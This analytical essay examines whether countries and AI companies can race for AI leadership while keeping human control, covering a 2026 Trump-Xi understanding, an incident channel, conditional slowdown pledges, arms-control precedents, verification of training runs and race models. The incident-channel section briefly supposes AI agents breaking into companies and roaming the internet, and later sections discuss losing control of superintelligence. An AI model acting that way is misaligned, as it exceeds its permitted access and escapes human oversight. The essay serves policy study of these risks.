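A country could delay for a long time without losing ground to its rival if the rival delayed too. Someone who wants both leadership and human control can therefore hope for an agreement, and there are two arguments that racing doesn't rule one out. The first is that rival states can compete over how capable their AI is while agreeing on a few acts that neither will let AI perform. The second is that a government or company can promise to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same, and keep racing until then.

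### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the AI talks with China, so his department was intensifying the competition in the same week that he was negotiating limits on it.

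Before meeting Xi, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", using "SI" to mean AI in general. Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) also quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully.

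Xi took a different line in their meeting that day, calling on the two countries to guard together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays this from Xinhua's official account, and the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* uses the same Xinhua wording. Neither article mentions an agreement about military decisions.

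Trump then told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports. He told NBC that they agreed on at least some minimal limits. When NBC asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026) in *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*.

Bessent made the military understanding public the next day on the business channel CNBC. Within a few hours of that interview, Trump announced at the White House that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of the guardrails or of when the two governments would negotiate them. At the same briefing, Trump promised to keep pushing for American data centres and said he would not allow American companies to build them abroad.

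No written statement released after the talks contains the military agreement, according to the US-funded broadcaster VOA. The Chinese account promises only greater cooperation on AI, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. But that same day, the leaders and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). That sentence was easier to agree on because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had already used it in 1985.

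Without a text, the content of the understanding depends on which of Bessent's sentences one picks, and he described it in three ways in one interview:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". This would cover a drone's choice of route.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This leaves out minor ones.
- No "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A president could order a campaign and then let machines choose every target.

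Bessent did not define "involved" either. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it allows some weapons to select their own targets after a commander launches them. Such weapons would satisfy Bessent's third version but probably not his first.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of the meeting. The later Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions, but it is vaguer, so each government has more room to say later that it meant something else.

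### Whether the race and the limits are separate subjects

The CNBC interviewer asked Bessent how the United States could work with China on military limits while also winning the race. According to Frudd, Bessent answered that these were "two very different" matters. He said the United States had to stay ahead in the race, but the promise about military operations had nothing to do with competition.

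He had been less categorical ten days earlier. In a speech in New York, he said that the two nations could show how to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The word "reconcile" implies that those demands and responsibilities are in tension.

For some acts, he is right that rivals can compete and still agree on limits. Neither government gains from a nuclear war that a machine starts by mistake, so neither gives up an advantage by promising to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. A state can want the best AI in the world for designing aircraft and medicines and still leave the decision to go to war to its president.

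However, the separation works because the agreement covers so little. Bessent's main worry was that attackers were using dangerous Chinese models for cyberattacks, but the agreement doesn't cover this, because a criminal gang that downloads a model is not launching a major military operation. The agreement also does nothing for a developer's ability to correct its system. Three days after the summit, Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field, as VOA reports. He was using "control" in its older sense, and having an officer approve every strike would not solve that problem.

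Xi doesn't separate the domains in the same way. At the White House in September, he said that the *development* of AI should always be under human control, which would put limits on the race itself. He also said that competition should be healthy and "within bounds", more like "a race of catching up with one another" than a wrestling match, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*. He didn't say what those bounds were, though, and Chinese companies have kept building models and chips. A country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader, but Xi could easily be worried about the technology as well. In the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026), a US official said that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain it.

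Rival governments have sometimes, but not always, kept talks on limits separate from their other disputes. In May 1972, Richard Nixon ordered the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and two weeks later the Soviet leadership received him in Moscow and signed limits on nuclear weapons. In July 2024, by contrast, China suspended arms-control talks with the United States over weapons sales to Taiwan. In November 2026 the AI talks survived the new chip rule, even though China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures that week. The end of the two countries' trade truce in January will be a harder test.

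### The incident channel and the 1963 hotline

Washington and Beijing have also agreed to warn each other when something goes wrong. Just before the September summit, Bessent announced a "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" and said the United States had proposed a channel for the two countries to notify each other, according to the Los Angeles Times. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders then agreed to it. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) summarises China's account of the talks, which mentioned continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI. Bessent also said in his New York speech that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

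The hotline between Washington and Moscow is a clear precedent for rivals cooperating without racing any less. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. Neither government wanted a war through misunderstanding, so in June 1963 they agreed on a direct teletype link. The agreement limited no weapons, and both sides kept building them. They first used the link in a crisis in 1967, during the Six-Day War, to tell each other what their forces in the Mediterranean were doing.

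But a hotline doesn't settle what each side should report. The Americans and Soviets dealt with this in a separate 1971 agreement, which obliged each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could risk war. The AI channel has no published equivalent. Public statements don't give a threshold for an alert, identify who would staff the channel, or explain what would follow a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out.

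It is hard to guess which incidents would qualify for an alert. If an American company's AI agents broke into another American company, the US government might see a domestic matter, while the Chinese government might want to know that such agents were loose on the internet. An alert would also reveal how capable the model was and how badly its developer had contained it, and a government in an AI race has a reason to keep both secret.

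Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's value would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it. An incident in February 2023 supports his view. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.

### Restraint on condition

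The second argument has a larger potential benefit than the first, because an agreement on limits would slow the race. Someone who says "I will slow down if you verifiably do" has a single conditional intention. They can keep racing without breaking a promise as long as their rival hasn't verifiably slowed down, so their position easily passes Bratman's consistency test.

In July 2026, AI company employees took this position in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that the Team Human campaigners cite. They asked governments for the option of slowing down together, so an employee can sign it and still train larger models until that option exists.

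In September, Amodei took up the theme in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry" and proposed three steps: companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies would then coordinate on the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match it, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

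It makes sense for Anthropic to admit evaluators first. Its promise to slow down if others *verifiably* do so depends on someone being able to verify it, and evaluators inside the companies could. Admitting them satisfies Bratman's requirement of means-end coherence, and it distinguishes Amodei from an executive who says he would love to slow down but does nothing to bring that about.

Two sincere parties can still race forever if each waits for the other. The condition can also be so demanding that nobody could ever meet it. Suppose a company will slow down only if all five of its main rivals do, and each rival independently has a 90 percent chance of complying. The chance that all five comply is

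0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent.

With ten rivals, the chance that all of them slow down falls to 35 percent. A company that intends to keep its promise would do better to set a condition it can accept, such as a slowdown by the rivals with most of the computing power.

Amodei's second step also has a legal problem. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and a prosecutor could see an agreement to hold back new models in much the same way. The companies may need a government exemption or order, which is a good reason for employees to address their letter to governments.

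Jensen Huang, who still led Nvidia at the time, rejected the whole approach and called for running as fast as possible. He and Amodei disagree about the value of a shared delay as well as whether rivals can be trusted. Amodei thinks a year's delay is worth having if everyone shares it, because researchers can use the time. But if progress makes AI safer, as Huang's remark about trust and innovation suggests, a shared delay also postpones the safety improvements, and no promise from China would make it worthwhile. Each man's position also suited his company, though that doesn't settle who is right. Nvidia sold chips to nearly everyone in the race and would have lost sales in a slowdown, while Amodei's company was near the front and would have kept its place.

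Trump's shift is harder to explain as conditional restraint. If he objected only to limits that bind America alone, he should have welcomed joint limits when Xi came to Washington in September. Instead, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. He said China's position was the same. The Straits Times reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Two months later he announced joint guardrails, after midterm elections in which voters had turned against unlimited data-centre growth and amid technology outages over which the White House cyber director lost his job. He may simply have changed his mind. His APEC speech doesn't quite contradict the announcement, since a deal between two countries is not "globalist", but its phrase "anything to control or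 stifle SI" would also cover joint guardrails.

### What the limits of 1972 covered

The United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side two sites for defence against long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. It left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States, and the Americans accepted this partly because their missiles could carry more warheads.

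Both sides kept building within these limits. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and kept that number, but it replaced 550 single-warhead missiles with a new type that carried three warheads each. The number of warheads on those launchers rose from 1,054 to

504 + (550 × 3) = 2,154.

The Soviet Union then put multiple warheads on its missiles too. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with such missiles before the United States went ahead with them.

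The precedent supports the claim that bitter rivals can compete and keep to a limit at the same time. It also shows that competition then shifts to what the limit doesn't cover. A cap on training runs would push companies towards better algorithms, much as missile designers turned to warheads.

The treaty on missile defence did more than the freeze, because it removed a reason to race. A country that fears its missiles won't get through will build more. Once both sides had given up most of their defences, each needed fewer missiles to be sure of deterring the other. The treaty held for 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

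Nixon's officials defended their missile-defence programme as a bargaining chip, arguing that the Soviets would make concessions to stop it. The Senate kept the programme alive by a single vote in 1969. A politician could defend AI data centres in the same way, and the argument would be respectable if he could say what he wanted in exchange. But a bargaining chip is only useful to someone prepared to trade it. Multiple-warhead missiles could also have been traded in 1972, and the Americans preferred to keep them.

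### What a rival can check

Cold War negotiators limited launchers because they could count them. Missile silos were large and took many months to dig, so satellites could photograph them. The treaty on missile defence allowed each side to check the other by its own technical means, and forbade interference with those checks or deliberate concealment. It also set up a joint commission to handle complaints. The system worked reasonably well. In 1983, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that the treaty did not permit at that site, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation.

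Satellite images could not show the warheads inside a missile. The United States and the Soviet Union did not let each other's inspectors into missile bases until their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention, another agreement of 1972, shows how a limit can fail without checks. It banned an entire class of weapons but had no inspectors, and the equipment for making these weapons looks much like the equipment for making vaccines. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

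An AI data centre is hard to hide, like a missile silo, but the trained model inside it is a file that someone can copy onto a few disks.

| Possible limit | What a rival can see from outside | What else it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Number and size of large data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Very little |
| Number of advanced chips | A rough estimate from sales and smuggling cases | A register of chips and visits to sites |
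| Size of training runs | Almost nothing | Records from the chips themselves |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Nothing | Testers with access to the model |
| A human involved in each major military operation | Nothing | Command records that armies keep secret |

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how the third row might become checkable. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and the developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run. The inspectors would take snapshots from a sample of chips and rerun small parts of the training to check whether the recorded training produces those snapshots.

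They wouldn't have to inspect many chips. If a forbidden run uses a fraction f of a country's chips and inspectors pick n chips at random, they hit at least one offending chip with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If a run uses 1 percent of the chips, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one chip used in the run. This assumes that the snapshots are genuine and that every chip is on the register. The second assumption is a big one, because estimates of the number of smuggled chips in China vary more than fivefold, and sampling from the register can't detect a data centre that isn't on it.

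Inspectors would also have to be quick. The Krasnoyarsk radar was still years from working when the satellites found it. But a country with ten gigawatts of data centres could finish a dangerous training run in about six weeks, so an annual inspection could easily miss the entire run.

The American lead makes this less of a problem for the United States. If it is eight months ahead and discovers Chinese cheating after three months, it has lost three months of its lead and can start again. China has no such lead, so it has more reason to insist on strict checks of American laboratories, though neither government has proposed letting the other's inspectors in. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange testing methods. That would help each side check its own models but tell it little about the other's.

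Bessent's understanding is in the bottom row of the table. A drone that waits for an officer's approval one day can act without it the next after a software change. Defenders can answer that the promise needs no inspectors, because no leader wants to lose command of his own forces to a machine. That argument is convincing for nuclear weapons, but much less so wherever an army gains an advantage by handing a decision to a machine.

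### Whether human involvement survives the competition for speed

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He said that without clear limits on which decisions must be left to humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He expects that fatal mistakes "will happen repeatedly until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

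This can happen without anyone breaking the Shenzhen promise. An officer who reviews 60 recommended targets in a ten-hour shift has ten minutes for each. If the enemy speeds up and the officer's own system starts recommending 1,800 targets a shift, he has 20 seconds for each. He is still "involved" in every decision, but he can no longer check much, and if the system is usually right, his superiors will ask why he held up the good recommendations.

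The figure of 20 seconds is plausible. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that intelligence officers it interviewed had often spent about that long on each person whom an AI system called Lavender marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed the account and said its analysts examine targets independently.

The main objection to Bessent's argument is that he treats competition and human involvement as separate subjects, although armies compete in speed and human judgement takes time. The promise to keep humans involved may formally remain in place while competition leaves them too little time to exercise judgement.

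Bessent's defenders can reply that starting a war is slow. Governments move ships and troops for days or weeks before a major operation, so a president loses little by taking an extra hour to decide. On Bessent's narrowest wording, then, the pressure of speed hardly matters. The reply is good for planned attacks but weaker for defence, because a missile can arrive within half an hour. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide. He correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. Human involvement was valuable because he had a reason to doubt the system and was willing to act on that doubt.

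An agreement could protect those conditions by specifying what the human must see, how long he has to decide, and that he may refuse. Liao wants the limits spelled out and says there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American military, but Congress has not passed them. An administration that wanted to put the Shenzhen understanding into practice could support such bills without waiting for China.

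The missile-defence treaty suggests that rivals could also limit whatever makes them hurry. Each side could promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on the other's nuclear command systems, since an army that expects to lose its communications within minutes will want machines that can respond without orders. That promise would be hard to verify from outside, but a breach might leave traces in the victim's own computers, which the victim is free to inspect.

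## What race models and experiments say about safety under competition

AI companies may cut their safety precautions because they expect their rivals to do the same, even if each would prefer a slow, safe race to a fast, dangerous one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor. The report also finds little evidence on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long run.

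Researchers study the AI race with mathematical models and with games in which volunteers play for money, because nobody can rerun the real race under different rules. These methods can show which assumptions lead to too little safety, but not how dangerous the real race is. Too little safety is not inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change how competition affects safety.

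### A leader with a rival close behind

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities describe each team:

- Capability, c, is how good the team is at building AI.
- Safety, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster, if the team wins.
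- Enmity, e, is how bad it is to lose. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest capability minus safety (c − s) wins, so precautions slow a team down. A team that trails by 0.2 could draw level by giving up a fifth of full precautions.

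Suppose that all teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e.

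The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking the rival, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, if the leader tried to be safer and chose 0.6, the rival could win with a safety level of almost 0.4. The rival would overtake, because that is better than the 0.3 it would expect from letting the leader win. If the leader chooses 0.4, the rival gains nothing by overtaking.

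Both teams want to avoid disaster, yet they end up with a 60 percent chance of one. Both would do better if they each took full precautions. The leader would still win, because it is more capable, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while its rival's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But if the leader took full precautions without a matching promise from its rival, the rival could overtake it.

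In this model, the teams race even though a disaster would be equally bad for everyone, so a shared danger isn't enough to stop them. They skimp on safety because the winner takes the whole prize and each precaution slows a team down.

A large enough lead solves the problem. Suppose skipping all precautions would save a developer a year, so that an eight-month lead is worth about 0.67. With enmity at 0.5, the leader can take full precautions, but with enmity at 1, it accepts a one-in-three chance of disaster.

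The rival's enmity, rather than the leader's own, limits how careful the leader can be. The more China feared an American victory, the less careful the United States could therefore be. Talk of a race with no second place makes caution harder if China believes it, while Aschenbrenner's offer to share the benefits would make caution easier.

The result also changes if safety helps a team win. Suppose half of all safety work causes no net delay, perhaps because reliable systems speed up a team's own research. A rival must then give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, so the leader can be twice as safe. If no safety work caused a net delay, no team would skimp on it, and Huang's claim that trust and innovation don't conflict would be right. Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that some additional safety work helps a country win. Even if that is true, competition would still push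 teams to skip the precautions that slow them down.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk before anyone knows who will lead. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The table applies their formulas with µ = 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
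|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams make a close race more likely, and information makes teams take risks they would otherwise avoid. A team that knows it is weak gambles, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

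*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that races with more firms are more dangerous. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when more firms share the same total, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has become a bad bet for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

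In one race model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer because they can do more safety work, which helps the case of politicians who want more data centres. In a crowded market, the extra resources make AGI less safe. Someone who builds data centres for the sake of safety would therefore also have to want few competitors, which concentrates power.

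### Three laboratories and a prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a numerical model of a race that looks more like today's industry. Three laboratories in one country compete during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory spends 5 percent of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between developing more capable models and serving customers.

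In a race model with three laboratories, a catastrophe at any one ruins all three. Otherwise, one laboratory wins a commercial prize. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds against that rival by 2.5. Going slower usually lowers the danger, because safety researchers learn more before each more capable system arrives.

Let V be the cut in hazard, added up over the whole period, if all N laboratories took one month longer. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves only V/N. The delay costs it r, the monthly discount for receiving its money later. It also costs κπ(N − 1)/N in lost chances of the prize, where κ measures how much a head start matters and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The laboratory accepts another month only if

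V/N ≥ r + κπ(N − 1)/N, or equivalently V ≥ Nr + κπ(N − 1).

With Gan's values, N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, the month must cut the hazard by

3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 8.25 percent.

If a common rule binds all three, none of them falls behind by waiting. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the hazard by as little as 0.25 percent, a threshold 33 times lower than without the rule.

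| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| The best common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

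Gan takes the 75 percent as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories spend half their compute on research. His model therefore shows how much difference a common rule would make if laboratories raced this hard, but it can't show that they do.

The best common rule is close to a halt, which few politicians who want to lead in AI would accept. The version with a year's delay is nearer to Amodei's "extra year or two" and cuts the risk from 75 to 47 percent. Under a milder rule, every laboratory would cut the share of its compute used for research from half to a quarter, roughly what Thayer's 75 percent pledge would require. The takeoff period would then last 22 months, and the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

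The contest matters less if the danger is smaller. With a 25 percent risk at full speed, the best common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, Gan can no longer fit the contest to the speed he assumes, because impatience and the fact that each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard would be enough to push laboratories past that speed. Surveys of AI researchers put the median risk at 5 to 10 percent, though the respondents weren't asked to assume a takeoff at full speed.

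### What the accord changes in the model

The companies that signed the White House Accord promised controls and audits but no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord wouldn't slow the race because each laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up. Audits could still push companies to do more safety work. If every laboratory spent 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall only from 75.0 to 53.6 percent. The laboratories would feel safer and put all their remaining compute into research, leaving none for customers. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent.

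A fall of 21 points is still worth having, and is about three quarters of what a shared one-year delay achieves in the model. But the accord sets no minimum for safety spending, let alone one five times higher. Turning its four layers into law wouldn't slow the race either if the law let each company set its own speed. The model also leaves out what might be an audit's main benefit, finding a dangerous system in time for someone to stop its release.

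A voluntary pledge on speed fails for a different reason. Each laboratory has an incentive to break it even if it believes the others will keep it. If all three promise to keep to the slow common pace, a laboratory that arrives one month early adds only about 0.08 percent to the hazard but gains 2.75 percent from earlier income and better odds of the prize.

If only one laboratory keeps the promise, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This benefits everyone else, but by Gan's formulas the careful laboratory would have about a 1 percent chance of winning the prize and would end up roughly a fifth worse off than if it had raced. Under a common rule, each laboratory's expected payoff would be more than three times what it gets from racing.

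Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about acting alone. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors' response to a little restraint depends on the value of the prize. Three laboratories that start level slow down in response if the prize is worth more than three times what each keeps without it, and speed up if it is worth less.

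Gan finds one way to slow the race without a rule. If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would choose the common pace. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals would also read what they published. Full publication would also remove the leader's advantage, so it would have little appeal for a politician who wants his country to stay ahead.

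We can learn little from his model about a laboratory that already has a large lead, because all three laboratories in it start level and choose one speed for the whole period. They also earn nothing from customers during that time. If customers paid more for safe systems, laboratories would have a reason for caution that the model omits.

### When rivals can watch and respond

A pledge is worth more if a rival can see someone break it and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. In their model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and there is no danger as long as that knowledge can handle the better firm's AI. Beyond that point, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits.

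The outcome depends on the effective hazard, λ, which sums up how dangerous it is to race from the edge of safety. Let α be how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, β how fast its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed. Then

- if λ < (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, and racing is stable;
- if λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable;
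- if λ > (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between them, λ = 0.9, where the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows gets 0.3448 from racing and 0.3396 from slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races. Two level firms would both do better if they slowed down together, and they can sustain that if each expects the other to start racing as soon as it cheats.

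In Fudenberg and Koh's model, shared danger can restrain rivals only if they think the danger is large enough. A government that considers catastrophe very unlikely would race, however sincerely it wanted to avoid one. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for firms, but they think it might also apply to the United States and China.

In the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so the same information lets them enforce a slowdown. But if firms can hide new models for long enough, pacing breaks down in part of the middle range, because a firm that cheats can build a large lead before anyone notices. This supports Amodei's plan to let outside evaluators into the companies first.

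A large lead doesn't guarantee caution here. If safety research is far behind, the leader may keep racing. When it does slow down, it doesn't stay ahead, because its rival keeps going until the two are level. Both then move at the pace of safety research.

### The experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play an AI race game. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs as rival companies, each choosing "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

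In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the player's own choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

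The table shows the average points for players who always make the same choice and how often participants actually chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
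| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

Choosing Unsafe was sensible when the maximum risk was 10 percent. At 60 or 90 percent, two players who trusted each other would have done far better by both staying Safe, yet more than half of all choices were Unsafe. Some of these choices may have been shrewd. A single Unsafe round wins the race by half a step against an opponent who always plays Safe, and in a nine-round game with a 90 percent maximum, it adds only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

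Both predictions the researchers had registered in advance failed. People were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60, and their taste for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern the researchers found afterward was imitation. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80 to 90 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

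The finding in the title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in the statistical model that included first-round choices. In the model without them, the effect was smaller and could have been chance. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. So the experiment gives some support to the idea that players who are behind take more risks, but it doesn't establish a general rule.

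The experiment also can't show that competition caused the risk-taking, because every participant had a rival and no group played alone for comparison. Fernández Domingos and Han assumed that Safe is slower and pays less per round, so the game can't test whether people would still choose Unsafe if safety helped them win. The loser also kept its earnings whatever happened to the winner, whereas in a shared catastrophe, staying behind would protect nobody. The models differ on whether players would then hold back together or race because they had little left to lose.

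### What follows for someone who wants both

None of the racers in these models wants a disaster. An executive who warns about AI and builds it anyway may therefore be sincere in doing both, and the harm can come from the rules of the race. Bueno de Mesquita makes a similar point in the UChicago Harris article, where he says firms may ask for regulation because common limits would free them from the pressure to sacrifice safety. Racing conflicts with the pledge in practice but doesn't make it impossible to keep, since even Gan's race leaves a one-in-four chance of avoiding catastrophe.

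If the executive races only because his rivals do, as this defence claims, he should support a rule that binds everyone in the race and help make cheating easier to detect. If he opposes every such rule, he needs another reason for racing. He could argue that the danger is small, that his lead is long enough, or that safety work benefits his company enough to make up for the effort. These are factual claims, and each, if true, would change the result in at least one of the models.

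A president can use the same defence about China, but he could ask Congress to impose something like Gan's common rule on the American companies. He has a reason to act because the companies can't restrain themselves individually.

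## The argument that the combination is incoherent

A common rule on speed would not satisfy critics who think the race has the wrong goal. They argue that anyone who pursues superintelligence gives up human control, however slowly they proceed. Other critics argue that racing ruins the security it is meant to provide, or that people who profess both commitments don't mean the one about control. One of these criticisms could apply to a politician without the others, so each needs its own answer.

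### The charge that the goal defeats the pledge

The simplest charge has two premises:

1. The AI race is a race to superintelligence, in the older sense of AI far beyond the best humans.
2. Nobody can control a superintelligence.

Critics conclude that whoever backs the race backs losing control.

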